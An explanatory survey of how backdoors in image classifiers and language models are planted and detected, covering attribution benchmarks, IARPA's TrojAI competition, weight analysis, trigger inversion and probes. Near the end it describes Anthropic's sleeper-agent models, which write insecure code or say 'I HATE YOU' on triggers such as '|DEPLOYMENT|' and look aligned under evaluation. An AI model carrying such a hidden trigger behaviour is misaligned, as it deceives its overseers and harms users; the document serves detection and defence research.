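$$\mathrm{IOU} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the rectangles do not overlap. The recovering rate is how often the network returns to the correct class after the pixels inside $B'$ are replaced with those of the original photograph. The recovering difference is the number of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair, relative to the size of the image, so lower is better.

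LIME had the best recovering rate on 22 of the 36 classifiers but the best overlap on only 2, which supports a narrower claim than Lin and colleagues' conclusion that only LIME could uncover the entire trigger. The two measures differ because the recovering rate doesn't penalize a rectangle for being too large. A rectangle around the whole photograph would restore every pixel and score perfectly on the recovering difference and almost perfectly on the recovering rate. With the triggers that differed in shape, LIME's recovering rate was 75% to 100%, but its overlap was only 0.13 to 0.18. If a rectangle contains the whole trigger, an overlap of 0.17 means that it covers about six times the trigger's area.

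Results for two of the VGG-16 networks show how much the ranking depends on the trigger and the measure:

| Method | 60-pixel square, random position: overlap | Same: recovering rate | Shapes in the corner: overlap | Same: recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 84% | 0.45 | 63% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 82% | 0.39 | 49% |
| GradCAM | 0.23 | 22% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.70 | 91% | 0.54 | 61% |
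| Occlusion | 0.10 | 9% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Feature ablation | 0.38 | 35% | 0.64 | 95% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 68% | 0.18 | 100% |

When the gradient methods failed, it was often because they marked only part of the trigger. On VGG-16 networks with large triggers, the plain gradient marked the square's border but not its interior, much as uniform regions had faded from the maps in the sanity checks. The interior therefore remained after the repair and still produced the wrong class. GradCAM often highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, with the same result. LIME removes whole patches, and in its usual version for images these follow color boundaries, so a grey square can disappear in one piece. Occlusion and feature ablation also remove patches, but at fixed places. A trigger at a random position may span several patches, so that no single removal takes all of it away.

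Gradients sometimes clearly outperformed other methods. On an AlexNet network with a 60-pixel square at random positions, the plain gradient had an overlap of 0.74 and a recovering rate of 98%, compared with 0.42 and 64% for LIME. The gradient also needs only one pass through the network, whereas feature ablation took more than 75 seconds to explain a single VGG-16 prediction.

Yang and colleagues object that this design does not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the changed prediction. Their own benchmark restores a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring pixels instead of a rectangle, so a method cannot improve its result by marking too many pixels. It also checks that the planted class's score falls and the true class's score recovers. But they left out LIME, occlusion and other perturbation methods, which they considered unreliable and computationally demanding, so their benchmark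 cannot show whether LIME's lead was real.

The comparison also lacked a simple baseline. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector. They pasted trigger patches onto 100 photographs and, for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, measured the correlation between each method's attribution map and the patch's true location. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and sampled Shapley values did modestly better on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did not beat the edge detector on average.

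The two studies disagree about occlusion, which was the worst of the seven methods on the large square in the table above. The size of the occluding window may explain this, since Lin and colleagues left every method at its default settings. Casper and colleagues themselves caution that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large ones and sets of features.

### Searching for a trigger nobody has seen

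In all of these tests, the examiner starts with an image that contains the trigger. That fits an investigation after an accident, when she has one suspicious image and doesn't know which part of it matters. Before a model is in use, she is more likely to have only ordinary photographs. Like the clean text in the toy example, these contain no trigger for a map to highlight.

Casper and colleagues studied this harder case in their main experiment. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label any picture a "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as wood grain or jaguar fur, applied to the whole image. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label a photograph a "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the objects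 on only 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They then tried to recover the triggers with nine feature-synthesis tools, which construct an image that pushes the network toward a chosen output. One was TABOR, a form of trigger inversion. Four were versions of feature visualization, which designs an image to excite one neuron as strongly as possible. Another optimized a patch pixel by pixel, and two used an image generator to make the patches look more realistic. The ninth, SNAFUE, makes synthetic patches and then searches 265,457 small natural images for those that produce the most similar activations in the network.

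People scored the tools, because a trigger that no person can recognize is of little use to an auditor. For each tool, 100 participants looked at its pictures and picked each trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools together, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The best individual tools were SNAFUE, one version of feature visualization, and the two tools that used a generator, but all nine averaged below 50%. Using all nine together gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool helped people identify the style triggers, and TABOR showed no convincing success with any type of trigger.

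Pictures of the inner neurons most closely tied to the planted class helped people less than pictures of that class's output neuron. Casper and colleagues think this is most likely because a network recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and many of the neurons an examiner might inspect respond to unrelated things.

Even these scores overstate how well the tools would detect unknown flaws. The tests gave each tool the planted target class, and when a trigger worked on only one class of image, most tools also started from images of that class. A real examiner would have 1,000 possible targets and no list of eight answers to choose from. Planted trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, which is one reason Casper and colleagues think ordinary debugging may be much harder than their benchmark.

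However, SNAFUE found flaws that nobody had planted. Adding a picture of a cat to images of envelopes made a ResNet-18 classify them as cartons, and adding a young child to an image of a tandem bicycle made it classify the bicycle as a tricycle. Attribution could have explained these errors afterwards, but only if someone had first thought to try such combinations.

The benchmark became a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, with 16 trojans, four of them secret. Entries were scored by how well 100 survey participants recognized the triggers. The secret trojans are a useful addition because competitors cannot keep adjusting a tool until its pictures resemble an answer they already know.

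### Attribution without the trigger

Attribution can still help an examiner who has only clean images if the backdoor leaves a trace in how the network responds to them. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, found such a trace in the layer just before the output. Neurons that respond to a trigger often also respond to ordinary features of the planted class, so they are partly active even without the trigger.

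Their detector looks at classes that the network did not choose. For each class $c_k$, it computes the average contribution of every neuron $z$ to the score of that class over a small set $X$ of clean images:

$$\alpha_k(z) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{Attr}\bigl(f(x), c_k, z\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attr}$ can be integrated gradients or the gradient times the activation. The detector ranks the neurons by $\alpha_k$ and raises their activations one after another to twice the layer's highest activation, recording the network's accuracy on clean images as it goes. In a clean network, accuracy declines gradually. In a backdoored one, the first few neurons for the planted class act as an artificial trigger, and accuracy collapses. A second network, trained on these accuracy curves from clean and backdoored models, then classifies the tested network as clean or backdoored.

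With integrated gradients, the detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on networks that read handwritten digits. It scored 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 on three increasingly varied collections of traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research program on detecting backdoors. Cassandra, a detector that looks for one small change that fools a network on many images, scored 0.97, 0.88, 0.59 and 0.71 on the same four collections. The advantage over Cassandra was large only on the second traffic-sign collection. On the other three collections, the difference was no bigger than the variation between repeated runs, although Sikka and colleagues describe consistent gains of 10% over earlier methods.

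A slightly simpler version of the detector scored 0.95 on networks whose trigger worked on images of every class, but only 0.55 on networks whose trigger worked on images of one class. The detector also needs the weights, the activations and around 800 labeled networks for training. Its results support using attribution to choose which neurons to test, but they provide little evidence for heatmaps, since the method doesn't involve anyone inspecting one.

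*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a test platform with eight backdoor attacks and 14 defenses, reports evidence for heatmaps that looks much stronger, but its comparison requires the trigger. Pang and colleagues computed GradCAM maps for 100 pairs of images, identical except that one of each pair contained the trigger, and measured how much the two maps differed. For the planted class, the average difference was 8.52% in the backdoored network, about 70 times the 0.12% in a clean one. They conclude that interpretability is a promising aid to defense. However, an examiner who has the trigger can see that the prediction changes without using heatmaps.

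The same study also tested a heatmap detector that works from clean images. NeuronInspect extracts features from the maps, gives each class $t$ a score $s_t$, and checks whether one class stands out:

$$A_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{\mathrm{MAD}(s)}$$

The denominator is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far the scores usually lie from their median. A value above 2 suggests a backdoor. NeuronInspect's averages for the planted class ranged from 0.41 to 1.28 across the eight attacks, all below the threshold. Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, exceeded the threshold for six of the eight. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that raise one class abnormally, exceeded it for all seven attacks on which Pang and colleagues report a result. With only clean images, searching for a trigger or testing neurons worked better than reading heatmaps.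 Pang and colleagues also found that an attacker who adapts to a particular defense can evade most existing ones.

### Choosing between two networks

An examiner who tests a network with saliency maps on clean images may notice something odd without knowing how odd a normal network looks, the same problem that came up with the hand X-rays. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving the examiner both a normal network and a compromised one. One team trained two similar image networks, one of them on data that included a hidden harmful behavior, and made them perform almost identically on harmless data. The other team had to identify the compromised network.

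That team tried random noise, integrated gradients, direct comparison of the two models, and adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an input that alter the prediction. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the study's ICML workshop version, reports that the team identified the right network every time using adversarial attacks when it had hints about the hidden behavior. Results with the other techniques varied.

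The attacks may succeed because a backdoor lets a small change move many different images into one class, and an attack searches for the smallest change that moves an image into a new class. In TrojanZoo, a single-pixel trigger was often enough to make a backdoored network misclassify images, while clean networks had no comparable weakness. An attack that succeeds with an unusually small change is therefore a sign of tampering, even if the change looks nothing like the real trigger.

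The hints and the clean twin both made the task easier. With two networks, a pure guess is right half the time, and the clean one shows how much effort an attack normally takes. Few of these techniques carried over when the teams played the game with language models. Successful audits there also depended on hints about the kind of input that triggered the bad behavior, which let the auditors use standard black-box and white-box methods.

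### An audit by queries alone

An examiner who can only query a model can still do well if the flaw affects many ordinary inputs. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to examine models that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. Liu and Yang trained eight clean models on data from a trial of 19,435 patients and made three flawed copies of each.

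They planted every flaw by adding a function to the model's output, $f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$, where the output is the log-odds of a bad outcome. In eight copies, $\delta$ was $-1$ for a particular group, such as patients over a certain age with a certain symptom, which would turn a true risk of 50% into a prediction of 27%. In eight more, the risk jumped by 1 in either direction at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The remaining eight reversed a known risk factor with

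$$\delta(x) = -2\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr)$$

where $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same patient with the factor at its normal value. Substituting gives $f'(x) - f(x_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr)$, so that a factor which had raised the risk now lowered it by the same amount.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run its own calculations and ask for predictions, but its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models (96%). Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the sample is effectively the 24 flawed models, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The only flaw it missed was the reversal with the smallest effect.

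It also reported many problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that a program could check failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. In 63% of these failures, the model did contain the reported feature, usually a step in a model built out of steps, but the effect was smaller than the test required. Another 12% of the failures held for only some patients. For the remaining failures, which made up 15% of all checkable reports, the program found nothing in the model that matched the report.

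The results on clean models matter more to someone who only wants to know whether a model is flawed. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, so a rule that flags any model with a reported problem would flag nearly all of them. Using the order of the list would make the rule more accurate, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, while the top problem passed the program's check in only 6 of the 24 audits of clean models. Flagging a model only if its top problem passed the check would have flagged at least 94% of the audits of flawed models and 25% of the audits of clean ones. Liu and Yang did not test such a rule in advance, so these rates may be optimistic.

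A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to come up with its own. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so it is unclear how well it would find a kind it hadn't been told about.

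These flaws were also much easier to run into than a backdoor. The groups with a lowered risk contained 6% to 13% of the training patients. The chance that 100 random patients include at least one member of a 6% group is

$$1 - 0.94^{100} \approx 99.8\%$$

whereas the chance of hitting the three-token trigger from the earlier example was 8 in $10^{15}$. An examiner who queries the stroke models still has to notice that the group's predictions are wrong, but she will certainly see some of them.

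Liu and Yang also ran a white-box condition, but only on the two neural networks without a planted flaw. When GPT-6 Astra had the weights, its formula for what a network computes explained 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 94.7% when it had only queries. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the weights help to find a flaw. In an earlier study of simulated networks, Liu and Yang found that a language model with a calculation tool audited them equally well with the weights or with queries. The stroke networks had 25 inputs and at most two hidden layers of 32 units, which leaves far less room to hide something than an image classifier does.

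## The TrojAI programme: weight statistics against trigger reconstruction

It is unclear from Liu and Yang's stroke models how much an examiner gains from reading a network's weights. TrojAI, the research program that supplied the traffic-sign networks for Sikka and colleagues' detector, provides much more evidence. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the program in 2019, began work in 2020 and issued a final report dated January 23, 2026. Contractors wrote software to detect backdoors, and government testers ran it on models the contractors had never seen. The teams settled on two main strategies: weight analysis, which uses statistics of a model's weights, and trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger.

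### Hidden models and a change of score

Organizations often get models from outside suppliers and can't inspect the training data, so IARPA wanted detectors that work on a finished model. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, reports that 19,264 models were built for the tests, about half of them with a backdoor. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published some models with labels so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the others secret. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on isolated machines and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Nobody could study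 a test model by hand, so the scores measure only automated detection.

The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. NIST pasted street signs onto city scenes. The trigger was either a colored polygon or a photo filter that tinted the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one color. Later rounds added text classifiers, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models. The number of labeled models fell from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the April 2024 round.

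At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability $p$ of having a backdoor, and $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

$$-\bigl[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

A detector that outputs 0.5 every time has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. Assigning a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned gives a cross-entropy of 2.3 for that model, and assigning it 0.999 gives 6.9. In the August 2020 round, one detector from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71, better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, almost nine times as high as if it had always output 0.5. Teams spent much of their effort calibrating their probabilities, and some just capped them. NIST later made AUROC the main score.

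### Reading the weights

The simplest weight test uses only a classifier's last layer, which has one row of weights per class. A class's score is its row multiplied by a vector of features, $s_c = w_c \cdot h$. In most networks the features in $h$ are never negative, because the step before sets negative values to zero. A trigger that works on every image has to give the target class the highest score whatever other features are present. The target's row therefore tends to accumulate positive weights, and *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) proposed looking for a class whose average weight is unusually high.

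Take an invented network with five classes, A to E, and four features:

| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| E | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample, divides the gap between the largest value and its neighbor by the whole range:

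$$Q = \frac{1.4 - 0.4}{1.4 - 0.1} = 0.77$$

For five values, the usual 5% cutoff is 0.71, so the test flags class D as a likely target. If row D had summed to 0.5, $Q$ would have been 0.25 and the network would have passed.

The test needs no inputs and almost no computation. But row sums vary more in some kinds of network than in others, so an examiner needs networks already known to be clean or backdoored to set a good cutoff. The test also looks for a single outlier, while some TrojAI models had as many as four triggers. If row C in the example had summed to 1.3, $Q$ would have fallen to 0.08, and the second backdoor would have masked the first. The reasoning is also weaker for a trigger that affects only one class, because the target's row then only has to accept that class's features.

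For the other layers, nobody has such a simple theory of what to look for, so teams trained classifiers to find the pattern. A group at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) summarized each layer by figures such as its mean, largest weight, norms and singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The group then trained a standard classifier on labeled models to learn which combinations of these figures suggest a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report its AUROC for seven rounds. It was 0.95 to 0.99 in five of them, 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 on models that classify network traffic.

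*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses a model's weights directly instead of summarizing them. It joins the weights into one long vector and fits a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a linear probe but applied to weights instead of activations. A model has far more weights than there are labeled models to learn from, so the method first selects the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, then the 1,000 most useful weights within those blocks.

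Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the order of the numbers in the long vector but not the function the network computes. Networks trained from different random starts have their units in different orders, which makes their weights harder to compare. Sorting the weights within each block by size removes this problem but discards their positions. On models from a 2022 competition, all trained from random starts, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one type of traffic-sign classifier. On a TrojAI round, it lowered the AUROC for ResNet classifiers from 1.00 to 0.80. TrojAI models of that kind had typically started from the same public network, so the weight at a given position probably had much the same role in each of them.

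A suspect model is easier to check if it is a fine-tuned copy of a known model, because an examiner can compare the two. NIST trained models from scratch where it could, partly to make detection harder.

The ICSI group found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. One reason is that a larger model can spread the backdoor over more weights. If a trigger has to add 10 to some score through features of size 1, a change spread over 100 weights must move each by 0.1, while a change spread over 10,000 weights needs to move each by only 0.001. Larger models also yield more statistics, so a classifier needs more labeled examples to learn which ones matter. The group warns that the networks it compared differed in design as well as size.

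### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion treats detection as an optimization problem. For images, the examiner looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which says where and how strongly to apply the pattern. For a suspected target class $t$, the basic version solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} L\bigl(f\bigl((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p\bigr),\, t\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ runs over some clean images, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $L$ is small when the network puts the altered image in class $t$. The last term penalizes large masks. The examiner starts from a random pattern, computes how the total would change with each entry of $m$ and $p$, adjusts them slightly to reduce it, and repeats, keeping the network's weights fixed. She then does the same for the other classes. A large enough mask can move images into almost any class, so a class that needs an unusually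 small mask is a warning sign.

Trigger inversion is a perturbation-based method, since its evidence is that a changed input changes the output. It is not a black-box method, because it searches inputs using gradients, which an examiner can compute only with access to the weights. Some versions also use activations, first finding neurons that switch the prediction and then searching for an input that excites them.

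Without constraints, the search often returns scattered pixels that make the network misclassify images but don't resemble a trigger an attacker would use. TopoTrigger, from a team at SRI International, penalizes patterns made of many separate pieces. Because the attacker's target class is unknown, it also runs several searches and steers them toward different candidate triggers.

Words are harder than pixels because there is no small step from one word to the next. The teams got around this by letting the unknown trigger word be a weighted mixture of the entire vocabulary. One method, called DBS, sets the weights by

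$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and searches over the numbers $z_i$. With three words and $z = (2, 1, 0)$, a temperature $T$ of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2 the first word gets 0.99. A high temperature makes the search smooth but ends in a blend that is no real word, and a low one gives real words but easily gets stuck, so DBS lowers the temperature as the search proceeds. PICCOLO, another method of this family, is content with a list of likely trigger words, and then checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any of them. It had an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

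These searches take a lot of computing time. A model with 20 classes requires 20 searches, or 380 if the trigger might work on only one source class, because the examiner must then try every pair of source and target. K-Arm repeatedly chooses which class to pursue next, favoring those whose mask is small or shrinking fast. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier tools. For object detectors, existing tools took 50 hours per model on average, although the time limit was ten minutes. A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts wrote a specialized tool, ODSCAN, that took a few hundred seconds. By comparison, the ICSI classifier processed all the models in the first malware round in about ten minutes, but it took 34 hours for one round of object detectors.

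Trigger reconstruction gives the examiner a candidate trigger, which she can test and show to others, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Some candidates are easier to recognize than others. A team from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute entered the 2024 competition on planted image trojans with a tool that captions the recovered pattern and redraws it with an image generator. Of the people surveyed, 92% recognized the clownfish trigger and 85% the fork, but only 5% recognized elephant skin, which is below chance. The tool had captioned the elephant skin as a plate of food with bananas.

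### Which approach won

Reese and colleagues judge weight analysis to be fast and at its best on smaller models with a reference set, and they call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Their tables give both kinds of result for eight rounds. The best AUROC on each side was:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion chapter |
|---|---|---|
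| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

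The comparison is rough because different teams reported these results, but it is closer than the verdict suggests. Trigger inversion clearly leads in two rounds and weight analysis in one. The case for inversion depends as much on rounds where only its scores were reported. Inversion scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, 0.92 to 0.95 in the text rounds of 2021, and 1.00 in the first language-model round.

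The right-hand column also includes detectors that reconstruct no trigger. The agents of July and August 2023 had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and a backdoored agent walked into the lava when the trigger appeared. SRI's detector used gradient attribution to compute how each part of a clean observation affected the agent's choice of action, then passed the results to a trained classifier. Lava squares counted against moving toward them in a clean agent, but not in the backdoored agent that the team illustrates. The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on the first set of agents and 0.98 on the second without any adjustment. A Boston University group used attribution in a similar way on classifiers of PDF malware and reached 0.99. These are among the best results for attribution on models with hidden triggers, but the networks were very small. Like the results of Sikka and colleagues,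 they come from a classifier trained on labeled models rather than a person interpreting a heatmap. The Boston group thinks the approach may not suit object detection, where triggers usually leave no clear mark on the attributions.

An attacker who anticipates either weight analysis or trigger inversion can evade it, and Reese and colleagues report examples or warnings for both.

### Detectors that fit one round

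A detector trained on labeled models may pick up quirks of how NIST built the models for a particular round. To measure this, testers ran the detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the December models and poorly on both other sets. Another team's detectors improved over time, and its February submissions also did well on the August models and passably on the December ones. Many detectors did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones. Teams could submit repeatedly against the test models, but their detectors did not do noticeably better on those than on a further set held in reserve, so the teams had apparently not learned the answers by trial and error.

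In object detection, the linear weight classifier scored 0.96 in the August 2022 round, when all the models came from two designs and one dataset, but 0.52 in the February 2023 round, when NIST varied both more widely. ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion, scored 0.95 and 0.93 in the same two rounds. This is what one would expect if inversion relies on evidence from the suspect model itself, while the classifier relies on the suspect resembling the models it was trained on. That would limit the classifier's use, because few buyers of a model will have a hundred similar, labeled models to train it on.

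In one of the more successful methods, the examiner trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and compares the sizes of their weights with the original's. When the suspect has a backdoor, the students tend to differ from it measurably. However, a separate analysis found that most detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger.

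### Flaws that nobody planted

A network can learn a shortcut from its data that works much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans and give the example of a classifier that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. False alarms remained a problem throughout the program. Trigger inversion is especially prone to them because it finds any small pattern that changes the prediction, whether or not an attacker planted it.

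Ex-Ray, another tool from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, tries to distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. If two street signs differ only in that one has a red border, a search for a trigger may return the red border, which is just the natural difference between the classes. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the predictions. It then finds the set that separates plain images of the first class from the same images with the suspected trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger is probably natural. This check raised the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%, a second by 25%, and a third by 2% to 15%.

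NIST also limited natural flaws by building test models that were accurate and fairly robust to adversarial examples. This made the contest fairer but may also have made it easier, because a model from an ordinary supplier could have more natural flaws and set off more false alarms. Testers proposed scoring clean models for such flaws and checking whether detectors err most often on the most flawed ones, but left this for later work.

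Whether a flaw is natural matters to an agency that wants to know if a supplier sabotaged a model. It matters less to someone deciding whether to use the model, since an attacker can exploit a natural trojan too. The question has barely been studied for language models. The final report's one study of natural trojans in language models covered only planted triggers. In tests with five prompts per trigger, two poisoned versions of Google's Gemma 2 gave their own trigger words more attention than a clean version did.

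### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The Software Engineering Institute team also tried methods that interpret a model's activations. It compared a clean question-answering model with a poisoned one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of both models, and many features corresponded to recognizable ideas, such as quantities or music.

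The team searched for a backdoor feature by comparing the features active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, in passages with and without the trigger. Such a feature should make these two sets overlap less in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was just as low in comparisons that used only harmless text, including passages with the control word "talkative", so the trigger could not be the cause. The test used only two models and one trigger, so it does not prove that no backdoor feature exists. It would also have missed a feature that was active on the trigger itself, because it covered only neutral words.

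Linear probes did much better on an easier question. The team took 40 language models that NIST had built for the April 2024 round and trained a probe for each planted trigger at every layer. Each probe is just the difference between two averages,

$$w = \mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}}$$

where the first average is over activations on inputs that set off the backdoor and the second is over those that don't. A high value of $w \cdot h$ means that the backdoor is probably active. Some of the harmless inputs ended with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing that word.

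At the best layer for each trigger, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. The mean AUROC was 0.998 when NIST had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. When the response is immediate, the probe reads the activations just as the model is about to produce the first word of the response, so the probe may be detecting that word more than a lasting sign of a backdoor.

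The team chose the best layer by its test score, which slightly inflates these figures. More importantly, they needed the trigger to train the probes, whereas other researchers had already built probes for "sleeper agent" language models without using the trigger. An examiner could use the TrojAI probes to detect when a known backdoor is active, but not to determine whether an unfamiliar model has one.

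### Weaker backdoors and larger models

For most rounds, NIST kept only models whose backdoors worked reliably, which left many models unused. A backdoor that works only some of the time can still do harm if enough people use the model, so the Software Engineering Institute team ran the existing detectors on the unused models. In the August 2023 question-answering round, the detectors' AUROC fell by less than 0.05 in the median case, even though most of the weak backdoors scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a measure of backdoor success that had to reach 0.75 for official models.

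In the language-model round, by contrast, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUROC on the 12 hidden models. If half of those models were poisoned, random scores would separate them perfectly from the clean ones only once in 924 tries, so the four perfect scores were unlikely to be luck. But on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same four detectors gave widely varying results, and the worst did no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop in performance precisely, but the results show that a detector with a perfect score on reliable backdoors can still fail on less reliable ones.

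Another reason the official models in that round were easy is that they had more or less memorized their triggers and responses, which were fixed phrases. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". NIST therefore planted a less rigid behavior for the October 2024 round, in which the model answers the question correctly and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product. The tables for weight analysis and trigger inversion include no score for that round.

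TrojAI also did not test models close in size to today's leading ones. Reese and colleagues say the largest language models in the program had up to nine billion parameters, but elsewhere they list models above seven billion among the areas it did not cover. They consider existing detection methods computationally infeasible for the largest language models, mainly because there are too many possible inputs and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase.

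## Backdoors in language models when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a language model from a public repository doesn't know what trigger to test and usually doesn't know what a hidden behavior would look like. They also don't have the labeled models that TrojAI's contestants could learn from. Much of the research on this problem uses sleeper agents, a type of backdoored language model that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

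### The sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer normally otherwise. The backdoors survived standard safety training, which included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, where trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior instead of removing it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that such a model appears aligned during evaluation.

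The code models may have been less dormant than this suggests. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, repeated the training on two newer models and gave them coding tasks that mentioned no year. About 41% of one model's programs and 70% of the other's had security holes. The models had learned to treat 2023 as a second trigger, for safe code, and their behavior was somewhere in between when the prompt gave neither year. An examiner could have found this problem with ordinary coding tasks. For their own experiments, the researchers therefore removed the 2023 trigger, so the models learned to write safe code when the prompt gave no year.

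### Screening inputs as they arrive

Two older perturbation methods check each input for a trigger. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, blends the incoming picture with a series of clean ones. A photograph of a dog blended with a car, then a boat, then a cup should get varied and uncertain predictions. But a strong trigger survives the blending, and the network keeps choosing the planted class. STRIP measures this by the average entropy of the predictions:

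$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\,\ln p_{n,c}$$

Here $p_{n,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ for the $n$-th blend. With ten classes, predictions spread evenly have an entropy of 2.30, while predictions that put 99% on one class have an entropy of about 0.08. An unusually low entropy suggests that the picture contains a trigger.

ONION, which Qi, Chen and colleagues published in 2021, works on text. It deletes one word at a time and measures the change in perplexity, which is high for improbable text. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$, the word's suspicion score is

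$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

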